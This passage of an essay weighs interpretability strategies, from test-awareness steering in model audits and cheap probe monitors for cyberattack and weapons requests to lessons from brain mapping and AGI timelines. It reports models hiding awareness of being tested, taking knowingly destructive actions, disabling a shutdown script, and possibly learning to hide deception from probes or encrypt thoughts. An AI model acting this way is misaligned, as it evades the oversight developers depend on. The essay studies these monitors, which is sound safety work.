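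Computing a contrastive direction takes two runs of the model, each on one sentence, while the SAE features required a dictionary for a commercial model. Each method produced at least one direction that increased several kinds of bad behaviour when suppressed in longer, multi-turn audits: the SAE's "fake or suspicious content" feature and the contrast between fictional and real scenarios. The contrastive method was therefore enough to show that the test results were partly misleading. The SAE also let the team search for changes by comparing versions of the model from different stages of training, and they found features that had become more active on misalignment tests. In this case, though, the team already had clues from the model's outputs about what to look for.

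The team couldn't rule out that the directions mixed test awareness with something closer to ethics, in which case suppressing one would also suppress the other. They also tested whether the features mattered without steering, using 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the features predicted which would be misaligned only slightly better than chance. The team didn't know the mechanism and suggested that circuit-finding methods might reveal it. The audit is evidence that these directions affect behaviour, but it doesn't provide the kind of explanation that bottom-up research aims for.

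### Internal evidence in later system cards

Anthropic repeated the experiment on later models. According to *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi's newsletter review of that model's system card, suppressing test awareness modestly increased cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from the operator, and had limited effects on other tests. Anthropic offered two explanations. The model might be easier to misuse in real conditions than in tests, or wondering whether a request is a test might be part of how it recognizes misuse, in which case it would do the same with real users. Suppressing the direction can't distinguish between these explanations, because it removes the suspicion in both cases. Anthropic also used natural language autoencoders in its audit of Opus 4.6, and they helped explain the model's unexpected replies in Russian.

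For Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, Anthropic monitored activations at scale across reinforcement learning transcripts and studied the internal representations behind destructive actions. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary, describes an SAE trained on activations from about two-thirds of the way through the model, with features labelled "strategic manipulation" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Anthropic used gradients to find which features mattered to an action, in much the same way as attribution patching.

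The conclusions have also become more ambitious. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, and that interpretability indicates "it is aware that these actions are transgressive" as it takes them. If that is right, teaching the model to recognize more bad actions may not help, because it already recognizes these as bad. But a feature that fires during such actions might also fire when the model merely reads about them, as with a feature labelled "deception".

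A claim that a model is unaware of being tested would be even harder to support. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, and that Mythos 5 doesn't always say so when it is aware of being tested. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic underestimates test awareness in that model. It adds that most of the models judging the results come from the same family as the tested model, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

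One company ran all these audits, chose the scenarios, directions and steering strengths, and reported the results. The audits are good evidence that internal methods can change how a developer interprets a test before release. We can't tell from them how many problems the same methods missed, because a problem that both the internal and external tests missed would not be in the report.

### Probes on live traffic

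Production monitors read far more text than audits do, so the cost of each reading matters more. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Checking every request with a second language model about as capable as the first can double the cost of serving it. A probe reuses activations that the first model has already computed, which by the team's estimate makes it more than 10,000 times cheaper than a language-model monitor.

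A plain linear probe scores each token and averages the scores, which fails on very long prompts. Suppose a harmful request of 100 tokens, each scoring +10, is hidden among 900,000 tokens of code that each score −1. The average is −0.999, almost the same as for the code alone. Taking the highest score instead avoids this dilution, but any single token can then cause a false alarm. If each token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of setting off the probe by mistake, a harmless prompt of this length would do so about 59% of the time. One probe the team tested caught every attack in a long prompt but also flagged 82% of harmless prompts.

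The probe they selected averages scores over ten-token windows, giving more weight to tokens that a learned attention formula marks as relevant, and uses the highest window average as its output. The table compares it with a plain linear probe, an attention probe that averages over the whole prompt, and Gemini 2.5 Flash used as the monitor.

| Error | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Selected probe | Attention probe | Linear probe |
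|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.05% |
| Ordinary long prompts flagged | 0.7% | 1.23% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 14.09% | 6.71% | 10.07% | 11.41% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.58% | 8.58% | 9.98% | 13.69% |
| Attacks in long prompts missed | 6.06% | 3.03% | 87.88% | 99.13% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 13.51% | 26.25% | 35.91% | 63.32% |
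| Known jailbreaks missed | 8.74% | 2.41% | 2.40% | 70.48% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 20.65% | 42.46% | 43.39% | 47.56% |
| Weighted error | 2.04% | 2.64% | 3.53% | 6.18% |

The selected probe's weighted error is nearly as low as the language model's. The probe missed fewer attacks than the model on long prompts and known jailbreaks, but about twice as many of the attacks that were spread over several turns or disguised as stories. Those extra misses have little effect on the weighted error because the team gave a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack. That weighting is reasonable for a public service, where nearly all requests are harmless. If 10 requests in a million were short attacks, the selected probe would catch about nine of them and wrongly flag about 7,000 ordinary requests.

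Building a production probe also takes much more work than the eight-second fit in the earlier example. The team trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error. They also had AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs, try about 2,500 designs. Cybersecurity experts wrote and labelled many of the examples. Training an attention probe on long prompts reduced its weighted error to 2.38%, but raised training costs 22-fold because the activations no longer fitted in the chips' memory. The window-based design came close to this error after training only on short prompts.

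### A probe first, then a language model

Developers can keep most of a probe's savings and correct many of its errors by sending only doubtful cases to a language model. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, the best arrangement sent 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash and made fewer weighted errors than either the probe or Flash alone. Another setting beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of its cost. The uncertainty ranges were wide, so the ranking of the best monitors is less certain than the difference in cost. Google has since put probes based on this work into public versions of Gemini.

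Anthropic uses a similar arrangement to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate that a linear probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 FLOP per token. Running a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier takes about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as much. If the probe sends 5.5% of traffic to such a classifier, the classifier still uses over a thousand times as much compute as the probe, averaged over all traffic. Reducing the number of doubtful cases therefore saves far more compute than making the probe more efficient.

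The team compared four systems. The first two use only language models, the third uses a small language model to decide what a larger one should check, and the fourth uses a probe for that first step. The fourth system's refusal rate comes from a trial on a month of real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 2025. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

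| System | Relative compute | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of input and output | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One check of the whole exchange | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small model, then larger model | 27.8% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then language model | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

An earlier published version of the first system added 23% to the compute needed to run Claude. If the version in the table added the same, the probe-based system adds about 0.8%. The reduction in compute is the clearest result here, though improvements to the rest of the software also helped. The probe-based system refused slightly more traffic than the two-model cascade it replaced.

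Its advantage in security is less certain. People spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to break it and found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. Because they found only one, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 0.028 per thousand attempts, a range that includes the rates measured for all the other systems.

Cunningham and colleagues also tested the probe by itself on about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts. It almost matched a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. Combining the two worked better than combining two language models, because the probe's errors were more independent of the classifier's. This directly supports the earlier argument that a second test helps most when it misses different things. The team chose the combination's weights using the same attempts they scored it on, so the measured gain may be too high. They also cut off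 each attempt at 20,000 tokens, which excludes the very long prompts on which Google's simpler probes failed.

The probe also had good labels. It learned from scores that a fine-tuned Claude model assigned to the training conversations, although the team found that the original labels from its synthetic data worked about as well. Such labels are easy to get because a language model can usually tell from the text whether an exchange gives dangerous help. No comparable source of labels exists for intent to deceive, so the success of these monitors is only weak evidence that a deception probe would do as well in production.

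Even for weapons, the refusal rate doesn't measure how many harmful exchanges the monitor misses. At a rate of 0.05%, the monitor refuses 500 exchanges in a million, and reviewers can read those to find the false alarms. The missed cases are among the other 999,500. If reviewers read a random 10,000 of these and found nothing harmful, they could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 300 in a million were harmful.

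## Brain mapping as a precedent for cost

Bottom-up work on language models is only a few years old, so it offers little evidence about how the effort it requires changes over decades. Neuroscience has a longer record. Connectomics tries to map every neuron in a brain and every synapse, the junction where one neuron passes signals to another. Researchers published the first complete map, of a worm's nervous system, in 1986. Since then they have greatly reduced the work needed to map each neuron, and they have had forty years to find out how much a finished map explains.

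### From tissue to wiring diagram

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) describes the usual procedure for mapping a brain. Researchers preserve a dead animal's brain with chemicals and stain it with heavy metals, which make the cell membranes visible. They cut it into sections 30 to 100 nanometres thick and image each one with an electron microscope. The thinnest nerve fibres are only about 50 nanometres wide, too thin for an ordinary light microscope. Software then aligns the images, identifies which parts of each image belong to the same neuron, and marks the synapses.

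The software has to follow each fibre from image to image, and a fibre one millimetre long runs through 50,000 images if each section is 20 nanometres thick. If the software matched the fibre correctly from one image to the next 99.99% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would have less than a 1% chance of following the whole fibre without a mistake. Some mistakes break one neuron into pieces, and others join two neurons into one. People therefore proofread the result, scrolling through the images to reconnect the pieces and separate the neurons that were wrongly joined.

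### What each map cost

John White, Sydney Brenner and their colleagues traced the roughly 300 neurons of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* with coloured pens on printed images, because their computer, which had 64 kilobytes of memory, wasn't powerful enough. The project took 15 years. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that it cost $16,500 per neuron in 2025 dollars, or about $5 million in total. If all of that had gone to labour at the $100 an hour assumed earlier, it would have paid for 165 hours per neuron, or about 25 person-years altogether.

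FlyWire, the map of an adult fruit fly's brain, is far larger. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) reports 139,255 neurons, 54.5 million synapses between them, and about 33 person-years of proofreading. At 2,000 hours per person-year, that is 28 minutes per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues report that tracing a neuron by hand takes about 11.2 hours, a figure from the team that imaged the same brain. At that rate the whole brain would have taken 780 person-years, so automated tracing reduced the human work about 24-fold.

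The fly map is also less complete than its neuron count suggests. Software detected about 130 million synapses, but a synapse is useful only if both its ends belong to identified neurons. Dorkenwald and colleagues attached 94% of the sending ends to neurons but only 45% of the receiving ends, because most receiving ends are on fine twigs that got less proofreading. The map also leaves out electrical synapses because the images didn't show them clearly enough.

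Mouse neurons take much more work to proofread than fly neurons. The MICrONS project, which published its results in 2025, imaged a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain. The cube contains 100,000 to 120,000 neurons and 523 million detected synapses. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, proofreading just the nearby branches of one large cortical neuron's output fibre takes about 40 hours, about 85 times the average for a fly neuron. People had fully proofread only about 1,700 of the cube's neurons. At 40 hours each, those neurons would have taken 34 person-years, as much as the entire fly brain took, although the smaller ones probably took less. E11 Bio (2025), a nonprofit that promotes its own alternative to manual proofreading, says that tracing about 1,500 mouse neurons took over a million manual corrections, or roughly 700 per neuron.

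Estimates for mapping a whole mouse brain, with about 70 million neurons, have changed quickly. *Scaling up connectomics*, a 2023 report from the British research charity Wellcome, estimated that proofreading would take about 100,000 person-years. That is 2.9 hours per neuron, far less than 40 hours because many mouse neurons are much smaller than the large cortical ones. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) gives the report's cost estimates as $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading.

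E11 Bio (2024) says that proofreading accounts for more than 95% of the total cost. By its own figures, which include about $800 million for aligning the images and tracing the neurons automatically, the share is about 86% at the low end of the range and 95% at the high end. Dollar estimates also depend heavily on wages, so person-years are a better basis for comparing projects. The $7–21 billion estimate for proofreading implies $70,000–210,000 per person-year, but at the $10 an hour that Zanichelli and colleagues give for outsourced proofreading, the same work would cost about $2 billion.

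In 2025, Google Research released PATHFINDER, a system that proposes ways to join fragments and rejects combinations that don't look like real neurons. Its developers reported up to 84 times as much proofreading per hour on high-quality images of mouse cortex. If this held for the whole brain, proofreading would take about 1,200 person-years, or two minutes per neuron, instead of 100,000. At Wellcome's implied wages, it would cost $83–250 million, about as much as imaging. Zanichelli and colleagues caution that other researchers still have to confirm the result on different kinds of images.

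Schons now expects a first mouse map to cost between $100 million and the low hundreds of millions. This forecast assumes that software takes over nearly all the proofreading. It also relies on newer techniques for swelling the tissue until light microscopes can resolve its synapses and for giving each neuron a distinctive combination of coloured proteins.

| Map | Neurons | Synapses | Image data | Human work | Work per neuron | Cost |
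|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, 1986 | 300 | about 5,000 | 4–12 terabytes at modern resolution | perhaps 25 person-years | perhaps 165 hours | about $5 million |
| Fly brain, 2024 | 139,255 | 54.5 million | – | 33 person-years | 28 minutes | about $14 million, at $100 per neuron |
| Cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, 2025 | 100,000–120,000 (1,700 proofread) | 523 million | petabytes | up to 34 person-years so far | up to 40 hours | $400–1,000 per large neuron |
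| Whole mouse brain, 2023 estimate | 70 million | – | 500 petabytes | 100,000 person-years | 2.9 hours | $7–21 billion |
| Whole mouse brain, if PATHFINDER's gain holds | 70 million | – | – | 1,200 person-years | 2 minutes | $100 million to low hundreds of millions |

An 84-fold saving on one step doesn't reduce the whole bill 84-fold. If proofreading makes up 95% of the cost and everything else stays the same, the total becomes

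0.05 + 0.95/84 ≈ 0.061

of what it was, a 16-fold reduction. After that, even free proofreading would save less than a fifth of what remains.

Brown, Farkas and colleagues (2026), in *ConnectomeBench2*, released more than 716,000 expert proofreading decisions on mouse, human, zebrafish and fly brains, and trained one model on both kinds of tracing error. Each correction a person makes can thus help train software to make later corrections. This works because each decision is about whether two fragments belong to the same cell, and that question has a right answer that doesn't depend on anyone's theory of the brain.

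### What the worm's map left unexplained

He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) cite the worm as a case where a full map of neurons and connections was not enough to explain behaviour, even though it should be the easiest animal to understand from its wiring. The map shows which neurons connect, but predicting behaviour also requires knowing how strongly each connection acts, whether it excites or inhibits, and how each neuron responds to its inputs.

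Much of this information is missing. OpenWorm, a project that began in 2011 to simulate the whole animal, had electrical recordings for only a few of the worm's ion channels, the pores that control a neuron's voltage. Its researchers had to estimate the rest from other species. The simulated worm can crawl, but it lacks other behaviours of the real animal, such as following a chemical trail or learning from experience. A newer simulation, BAAIWorm (2024), adds basic sensing and a realistic zigzag path.

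Some signals also bypass the wiring. The worm's genes encode more than 300 neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can pass between neurons without a synapse. In a 2023 experiment described by Zanichelli and colleagues, Randi and colleagues used light to activate individual neurons and recorded how others responded. Across 23,433 pairs of neurons, the signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring, because neurons also signal outside synapses.

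Recordings from living worms could fill some of the gaps, but the best cover only about half the neurons for a few minutes. Individual neurons are hard to follow in an animal that keeps bending. So forty years after the map, researchers still don't have all the measurements they need to turn it into a working model.

Vilas and colleagues point out that neural circuits rarely match the steps of an algorithm one-to-one, so a list of circuits doesn't directly explain what the brain is doing. More measurements wouldn't solve this problem. Vilas and colleagues also cite a verdict that large brain-mapping efforts "overpromised and underdelivered".

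### What the fly's map predicted

The fly has produced better results. In 2024 a group at the University of California, Berkeley, built a simulation from the fly's wiring. As Schons describes it, the researchers sent artificial sugar signals into the taste neurons and let the activity spread. Each simulated neuron fired according to its inputs, the strength of its connections, and whether they were excitatory or inhibitory. The researchers estimated the strength of a connection from its number of synapses, and whether it was excitatory or inhibitory from software predictions of which chemical the neuron releases.

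The simulated activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, and the model reproduced aspects of feeding and grooming. This is strong evidence that wiring can predict function, because the model used little other information. But most of the simulated brain was silent during the feeding test, and the model didn't reproduce flight, learning or courtship. The researchers also chose the input and the behaviour in advance, so their question was top-down even though the map was built bottom-up.

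Dorkenwald and colleagues used the map in two other ways. They started from the taste neurons and calculated which neurons would probably receive their signals next, and the result matched an earlier experiment that had labelled those receiving neurons in real flies. They also traced the paths from the three small eyes on top of the fly's head to the neurons that control movement. The pattern of excitation and inhibition along these paths suggests how a tilted fly might use differences in light to level itself. Other researchers still have to test this hypothesis, but few people could have formed it in such detail without the map.

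*The Mind of a Mouse*, which argues for mapping the whole mouse brain, says it is increasingly difficult to imagine studying the best-mapped parts of the fly brain while ignoring their wiring. The paper is advocacy, but this claim fits the examples. A map can justify its cost as a reference that makes many later experiments cheaper, even if it doesn't explain the brain by itself.

### A chip with perfect data

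Brain maps leave out so much that missing data might explain all their failures. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017) by applying standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers. They had the complete wiring of its roughly 3,500 transistors, could record all of them without noise, and could disable any one of them. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

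In one experiment, researchers disabled each transistor in a microprocessor in turn and checked which games still ran. Some transistors were essential to only one game, but none were dedicated to a particular game. They carry out simple operations, such as steps in adding two numbers, and a game fails if it depends on the missing one. A neuroscientist who found neurons that were essential only to Donkey Kong might still call them Donkey Kong cells. In another test, the activity of some transistors tracked the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although their relationship to brightness was very indirect.

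The methods found real patterns in the data, but they didn't recover the organization that an engineer who knows the chip could describe. Interpretability researchers use similar methods. Disabling a transistor is like removing a component in a circuit study, and finding a transistor that tracks brightness is like labeling a feature by the texts on which it fires. Either method can suggest a role that the part doesn't have.

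The experiment shows that perfect data doesn't guarantee an explanation. Engineers can still explain this chip, because they know what it is for and designed its parts to serve that purpose. Some interpretability methods, such as causal scrubbing, are also more demanding than disabling transistors one at a time, as Jonas and Kording did. A chip also has much less redundancy than a trained network, which can compensate for damage, as GPT-2 small did.

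### What is free in a neural network

Vilas and colleagues argue that neuroscience and interpretability have similar goals and differ mainly in what they study, with artificial networks being much more accessible than brains. This access greatly reduces the data and labor needed to obtain the wiring. At two bytes per weight, the complete wiring of an eight-billion-parameter model fits in a 16-gigabyte file, with every connection strength exact and no need for proofreading. By the mouse estimate, comparable wiring would require 500 petabytes of images, about 30 million times as much data, and 100,000 person-years of corrections, and the connection strengths would still be uncertain.

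Recording and intervention also take little work in a language model. A researcher with an open model can save every activation on every token, repeat the run exactly, and change any number partway through. No one has recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once with single-neuron resolution. The Randi experiment needed genetically altered worms and special microscopes to measure 23,433 pairs of neurons, whereas attribution patching can estimate the effect of every connection in a language model in a few passes.

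Obtaining the wiring diagram takes up most of the budget for brain mapping but costs nothing for a neural network, so interpretability begins with the kind of data that connectomics has spent forty years trying to obtain. This is a reason to expect faster progress than neuroscientists have made on the worm. When an explanation conflicts with the wiring, researchers can find out why quickly, without first developing new imaging tools.

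However, a neuron has a membrane, so people can usually agree where one cell ends and the next begins. A language model's features have no such boundaries, and nobody has an independent way to check whether a feature is one real unit, half of one or a mixture of two. Part of the mapping cost therefore returns as the cost of training dictionaries, and there are no agreed right answers from which software could learn to proofread features, as it can with neurons.

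Biologists have a milder version of this problem. Dorkenwald and colleagues say that some large fly neurons have sections that work somewhat independently, so the sections may be better units than whole cells. One such neuron, CT1, sends signals to 6,399 others. But biologists can redraw the map with sections as the units, because it records where every synapse is.

Brain maps also stay useful for longer than dictionaries for language models. When researchers compared FlyWire with an earlier map of part of another fly's brain, the numbers of each cell type and the strong connections largely agreed. One fly can therefore stand in for most others, and the species changes slowly. Language models are soon replaced, so although developers can copy a model exactly, which biologists can't do with a brain, they have less time over which to spread the cost of studying it.

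He and colleagues also warn that mapping the wiring in detail is only part of the task. For example, researchers studying deception can ask which components produce it, what steps those components carry out, and what function it serves in the model's overall behaviour. In their view, interpretability had mostly studied the components and begun to study the steps, but had paid little attention to function or to a formal definition of lying. A better map of the components wouldn't supply that definition, and without the definition researchers can't say which circuit they are looking for.

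### The cost lesson that survives

Connectomics gives bottom-up researchers good reason to think that the labour their work requires today could fall. Software cut the work per neuron in the fly from 11 hours to half an hour, and it may cut hours to minutes for the mouse. One cost estimate fell from billions of dollars to hundreds of millions within about three years. Faster circuit searches and automatic feature labels have begun to bring similar savings to interpretability.

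But the savings in connectomics came from tracing, and the cost of getting from wiring to behaviour hasn't fallen comparably. Researchers don't have a price for that step, since nobody has completed it for any whole animal. A language model's connections are known from the start, so interpretation makes up much more of the remaining work. Software can do the parts of interpretation whose answers can be checked. Explaining why a model deceived someone is harder to automate, because people don't yet agree on what would count as a correct explanation.

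## Arguments from how much time is left

Interpretability researchers may have much less time than neuroscientists, who have studied the worm's wiring for forty years and can keep going because the worm isn't changing. If AI becomes powerful enough to do great harm within a few years, a method that takes ten years to mature will be ready too late, and a less complete one that works now may be more useful. This favours the top-down program, because its methods mostly work already, while the largest results promised by the bottom-up program are still to come.

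### The case for methods that work now

In December 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer networks. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends starting from a problem that matters for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work. Nobody can study AGI yet, so researchers pick a proxy task, which is a measurable task on today's models that should track progress on the real problem. They try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, steering or fitting a probe. They develop something more complicated only if these fail. Researchers can still follow their curiosity, but the team aims to check after two weeks whether a direction has produced anything testable.

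One of the team's examples didn't involve activations. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down while it was working through a list of mathematics problems. This looked like self-preservation, but the team read the model's reasoning and found signs that the model was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When the prompt made clear that shutdown came first, the model always complied.

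The team also cites the Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit, in which a direction from a single pair of prompts suppressed the model's awareness of being tested. Nanda said in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the same month, that the field's ambitious work was basically useless for that problem. This goes too far, since one SAE feature had similar effects.

Google DeepMind thinks complete reverse-engineering is out of reach, partly because dictionaries still have large errors and models compensate for disabled parts. It also points out that models now act over many steps and use outside tools, which makes the computation to explain much longer. The team doesn't rule out success with more time and calls reverse-engineering "one bet among several".

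The team wants its work to pay off within about ten years, and it thinks AGI in two to five years is likely enough to favour work that would be useful by then. Short timelines are only part of its case. It also thinks research with frequent tests makes faster progress for the same effort, which would be true even if AGI were 20 years away.

Dan Hendrycks, a co-author of *Representation Engineering*, reaches a similar conclusion without relying on timelines. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), he and Laura Hiscott argue that AI models are complex systems like the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracing molecules. A large model's weights take up terabytes, and they doubt that anyone could explain its behaviour briefly enough for a person to grasp. A short explanation would also leave out the unusual cases, where safety problems often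 arise. They want funders to scale down bottom-up work and plan on the assumption that it will fail.

The argument about compression counts against promises of complete understanding, but it doesn't show that top-down methods handle unusual cases better. A probe discards far more of the model than a circuit does, so it is at least as likely to miss those cases. An explanation can also be useful even if it is too large for one person to remember. Biologists use the fly's wiring diagram by looking up the part they need.

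### The case for deeper understanding

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, drew the opposite conclusion from short timelines. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in advanced models, like an MRI scan, within five to ten years. But he also thought AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, so he wanted more people and money for interpretability. The essay set out Anthropic's goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027, and the audits described earlier fall well short of that.

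Amodei also argued that export controls on chips could give democracies a lead of one or two years over China, and that they could spend part of it on interpretability before building the most powerful systems. His estimates put the scan between 2030 and 2035, at least three years after his earliest date for powerful AI. A two-year delay would be long enough only if powerful AI came later than that date or interpretability advanced faster than he expected. But he thinks partial progress helps, because each advance makes it easier to find some problems.

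In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao argues that AGI will probably look very different from current models, so researchers need knowledge that will still apply to it. He compares a safety method that works for unknown reasons to fixing software by switching settings until the fault disappears. Nobody can predict when such a fix will fail. He proposes working up to large models from small ones. If researchers had a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, studying it would teach them how to build an interpretable GPT-2.

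ARC makes a similar case for starting small. It thinks ambitious researchers have put too much effort into partly understanding enormous models and too little into fully understanding slightly complex ones. It expects that people will have to find models with a few hundred parameters easy to understand before they can understand models with billions. ARC's own difficulties with a 432-parameter model support starting small, but they also suggest that ten years may be optimistic for a large model.

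A commenter on Gao's essay argues that methods that take few resources can achieve only so much. They usually produce a signal, such as a probe's deception score, which developers then use to improve the model. Training a model to lower its score can teach it to hide deception from the probe. Using the score only to choose between training methods would slow this down but not prevent it. With a deeper understanding of the model, developers might find and correct the cause of the deception, and the deception might be harder to hide. Another commenter adds that in the worst case an AI could encrypt its thoughts.

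This worry is strongest when developers optimize against a probe, and weaker when they use the probe only as an alarm. The commenters have no evidence that circuit methods would work better under the same pressure. Still, if the ceiling is real, a method that takes few resources will be less useful on later models than its success on today's models suggests.

### What the ambitious option would have to be worth

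An illustrative calculation shows where the two sides disagree. Let *V* be the value of succeeding at ambitious interpretability, measured as a multiple of the value of a cheap method that works. The two options have equal expected value when

*V* = *p*_cheap / (*p*_time × *p*_success).

Here *p*_cheap is the chance that the cheap method works when it matters, *p*_time is the chance that there is enough time for the ambitious work, and *p*_success is the chance that the ambitious work succeeds given enough time.

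Suppose ambitious work needs ten years, the chance of having ten years is 30%, and the chance of success given that time is 20%. Its chance of succeeding in time is then 6%. If the cheaper method is certain to work, ambitious success has to be worth about 17 times as much as the cheaper method's success for the two to have equal expected value. If AI labour cuts the ten years to two, and the chance of having two years is 80%, the ratio falls to about 6.

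| Assumptions | Enough time | Success given time | Cheap method works | Break-even *V* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help from AI | 30% | 20% | 100% | 17 |
| AI labour cuts ten years to two | 80% | 20% | 100% | 6 |
| The same, but success is less likely | 80% | 5% | 100% | 25 |
| No help from AI; cheap method may fail | 30% | 20% | 50% | 8 |
| AI labour helps; cheap method may fail | 80% | 20% | 50% | 3 |

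Google DeepMind and Hendrycks mainly dispute the chance of success, while Gao and the commenter mainly dispute whether methods that need few resources will keep working. Amodei's policy proposals would raise the chance of having enough time. Raising that chance from 30% to 40% would lower the first figure in the table from 17 to about 12.

The formula also assigns no value to a failed ambitious project, which is too low. Google DeepMind itself considers SAEs useful for discovering unexpected things in a model. If failed ambitious work had half the value of a less ambitious method that works, the first break-even figure would fall to about 9.

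*V* also has an upper limit. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 30%. If cheap methods reduced it by one percentage point, ambitious success would have to reduce it by 17 points to break even, which is at least possible. If cheap methods reduced it by five points, ambitious success would have to reduce it by 85, which is more than the whole risk. The case for ambitious work therefore depends heavily on cheap methods achieving little, so the argument about a ceiling matters more than it first appears.

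### Forecasts of the time available

*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, a January 2026 essay, collects several forecasts. In work by the Forecasting Research Institute and METR, which measures AI capabilities, experts gave a 20% chance that AI research and development would go three times faster by 2029. Superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, gave 8%. The AI Futures Project predicted that AI could make algorithmic progress ten times faster in December 2031. OpenAI's target for a true automated AI researcher is March 2028.

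None of these is a forecast of the chance of having ten years. Given the first pair, an 80% chance of having two years looks reasonable, but both numbers predate the 2026 results on automated research and may now be too low.

AI labour may also speed up the development of AI itself. Suppose it makes interpretability research *s* times faster and AI progress *r* times faster. Ten years of interpretability work then fits into the time available only if powerful AI is at least

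10 × *r* / *s*

years away at today's pace. If interpretability goes five times faster and AI progress doesn't change, the answer is two years. If both go five times faster, it is ten years again, and the break-even figure returns to 17. This is a realistic concern. Forethought, a research organization, puts the chance at about 60% that full automation of AI research would compress more than three years of progress into less than one.

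The January essay also estimates how much automation would speed up different kinds of research. Its author scored ten areas on seven factors, such as how easily researchers can check results, and included language models' ratings in the averages. Capabilities research averaged 6.45 out of 10 and safety research 5.21, with interpretability at 5.53. The author spent about a week on this and warns that the result is sensitive to how the factors are weighted. If the order is right, *r* will rise before *s* does, and it is too optimistic to assume that AI labour simply cuts ten years to two.

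### What automated researchers have done

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested whether AI agents could reduce ten faults, including deception and sycophancy, in models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each fault, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one GPU, and received a score.

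On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share over three to five benchmarks. A method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero overall. A separate program rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that, for each of the ten faults, the top method also improved scores on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The team also paid 28 safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect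 score, compared with 20% for the human researchers.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this wasn't a fair contest. The human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The difference in cost is clearer. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, and a human researcher cost $150. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea, so five of them cost about $130 plus GPU time, compared with up to $1,200 for one person's eight hours. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

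Anthropic had reported a similar result on its *Alignment Science Blog* earlier in 2026, saying that its agents outperformed human researchers at training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

The August study is good evidence that AI can search quickly for methods when a benchmark can score them. It is weaker evidence about interpretability, because the agents changed the models' behaviour without having to explain it. Chen and colleagues chose these faults partly because public benchmarks exist for them. They contrast these faults with the problem of eliciting what a model knows, where success is much harder to measure.

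### Which program automation would help more

Bottom-up research seems well suited to automation because much of it is routine work, such as labelling features and testing connections. In the January essay, interpretability scored 7.62 for having short tasks and 7.88 for being limited by labour more than by compute. But it scored only 3.88 for the quality of feedback, meaning how easily researchers can tell whether they have made progress. If that score rose to 7.5, the score for pre-training algorithms, interpretability's total would rise from 5.53 to about 6.6, just above the average for capabilities research.

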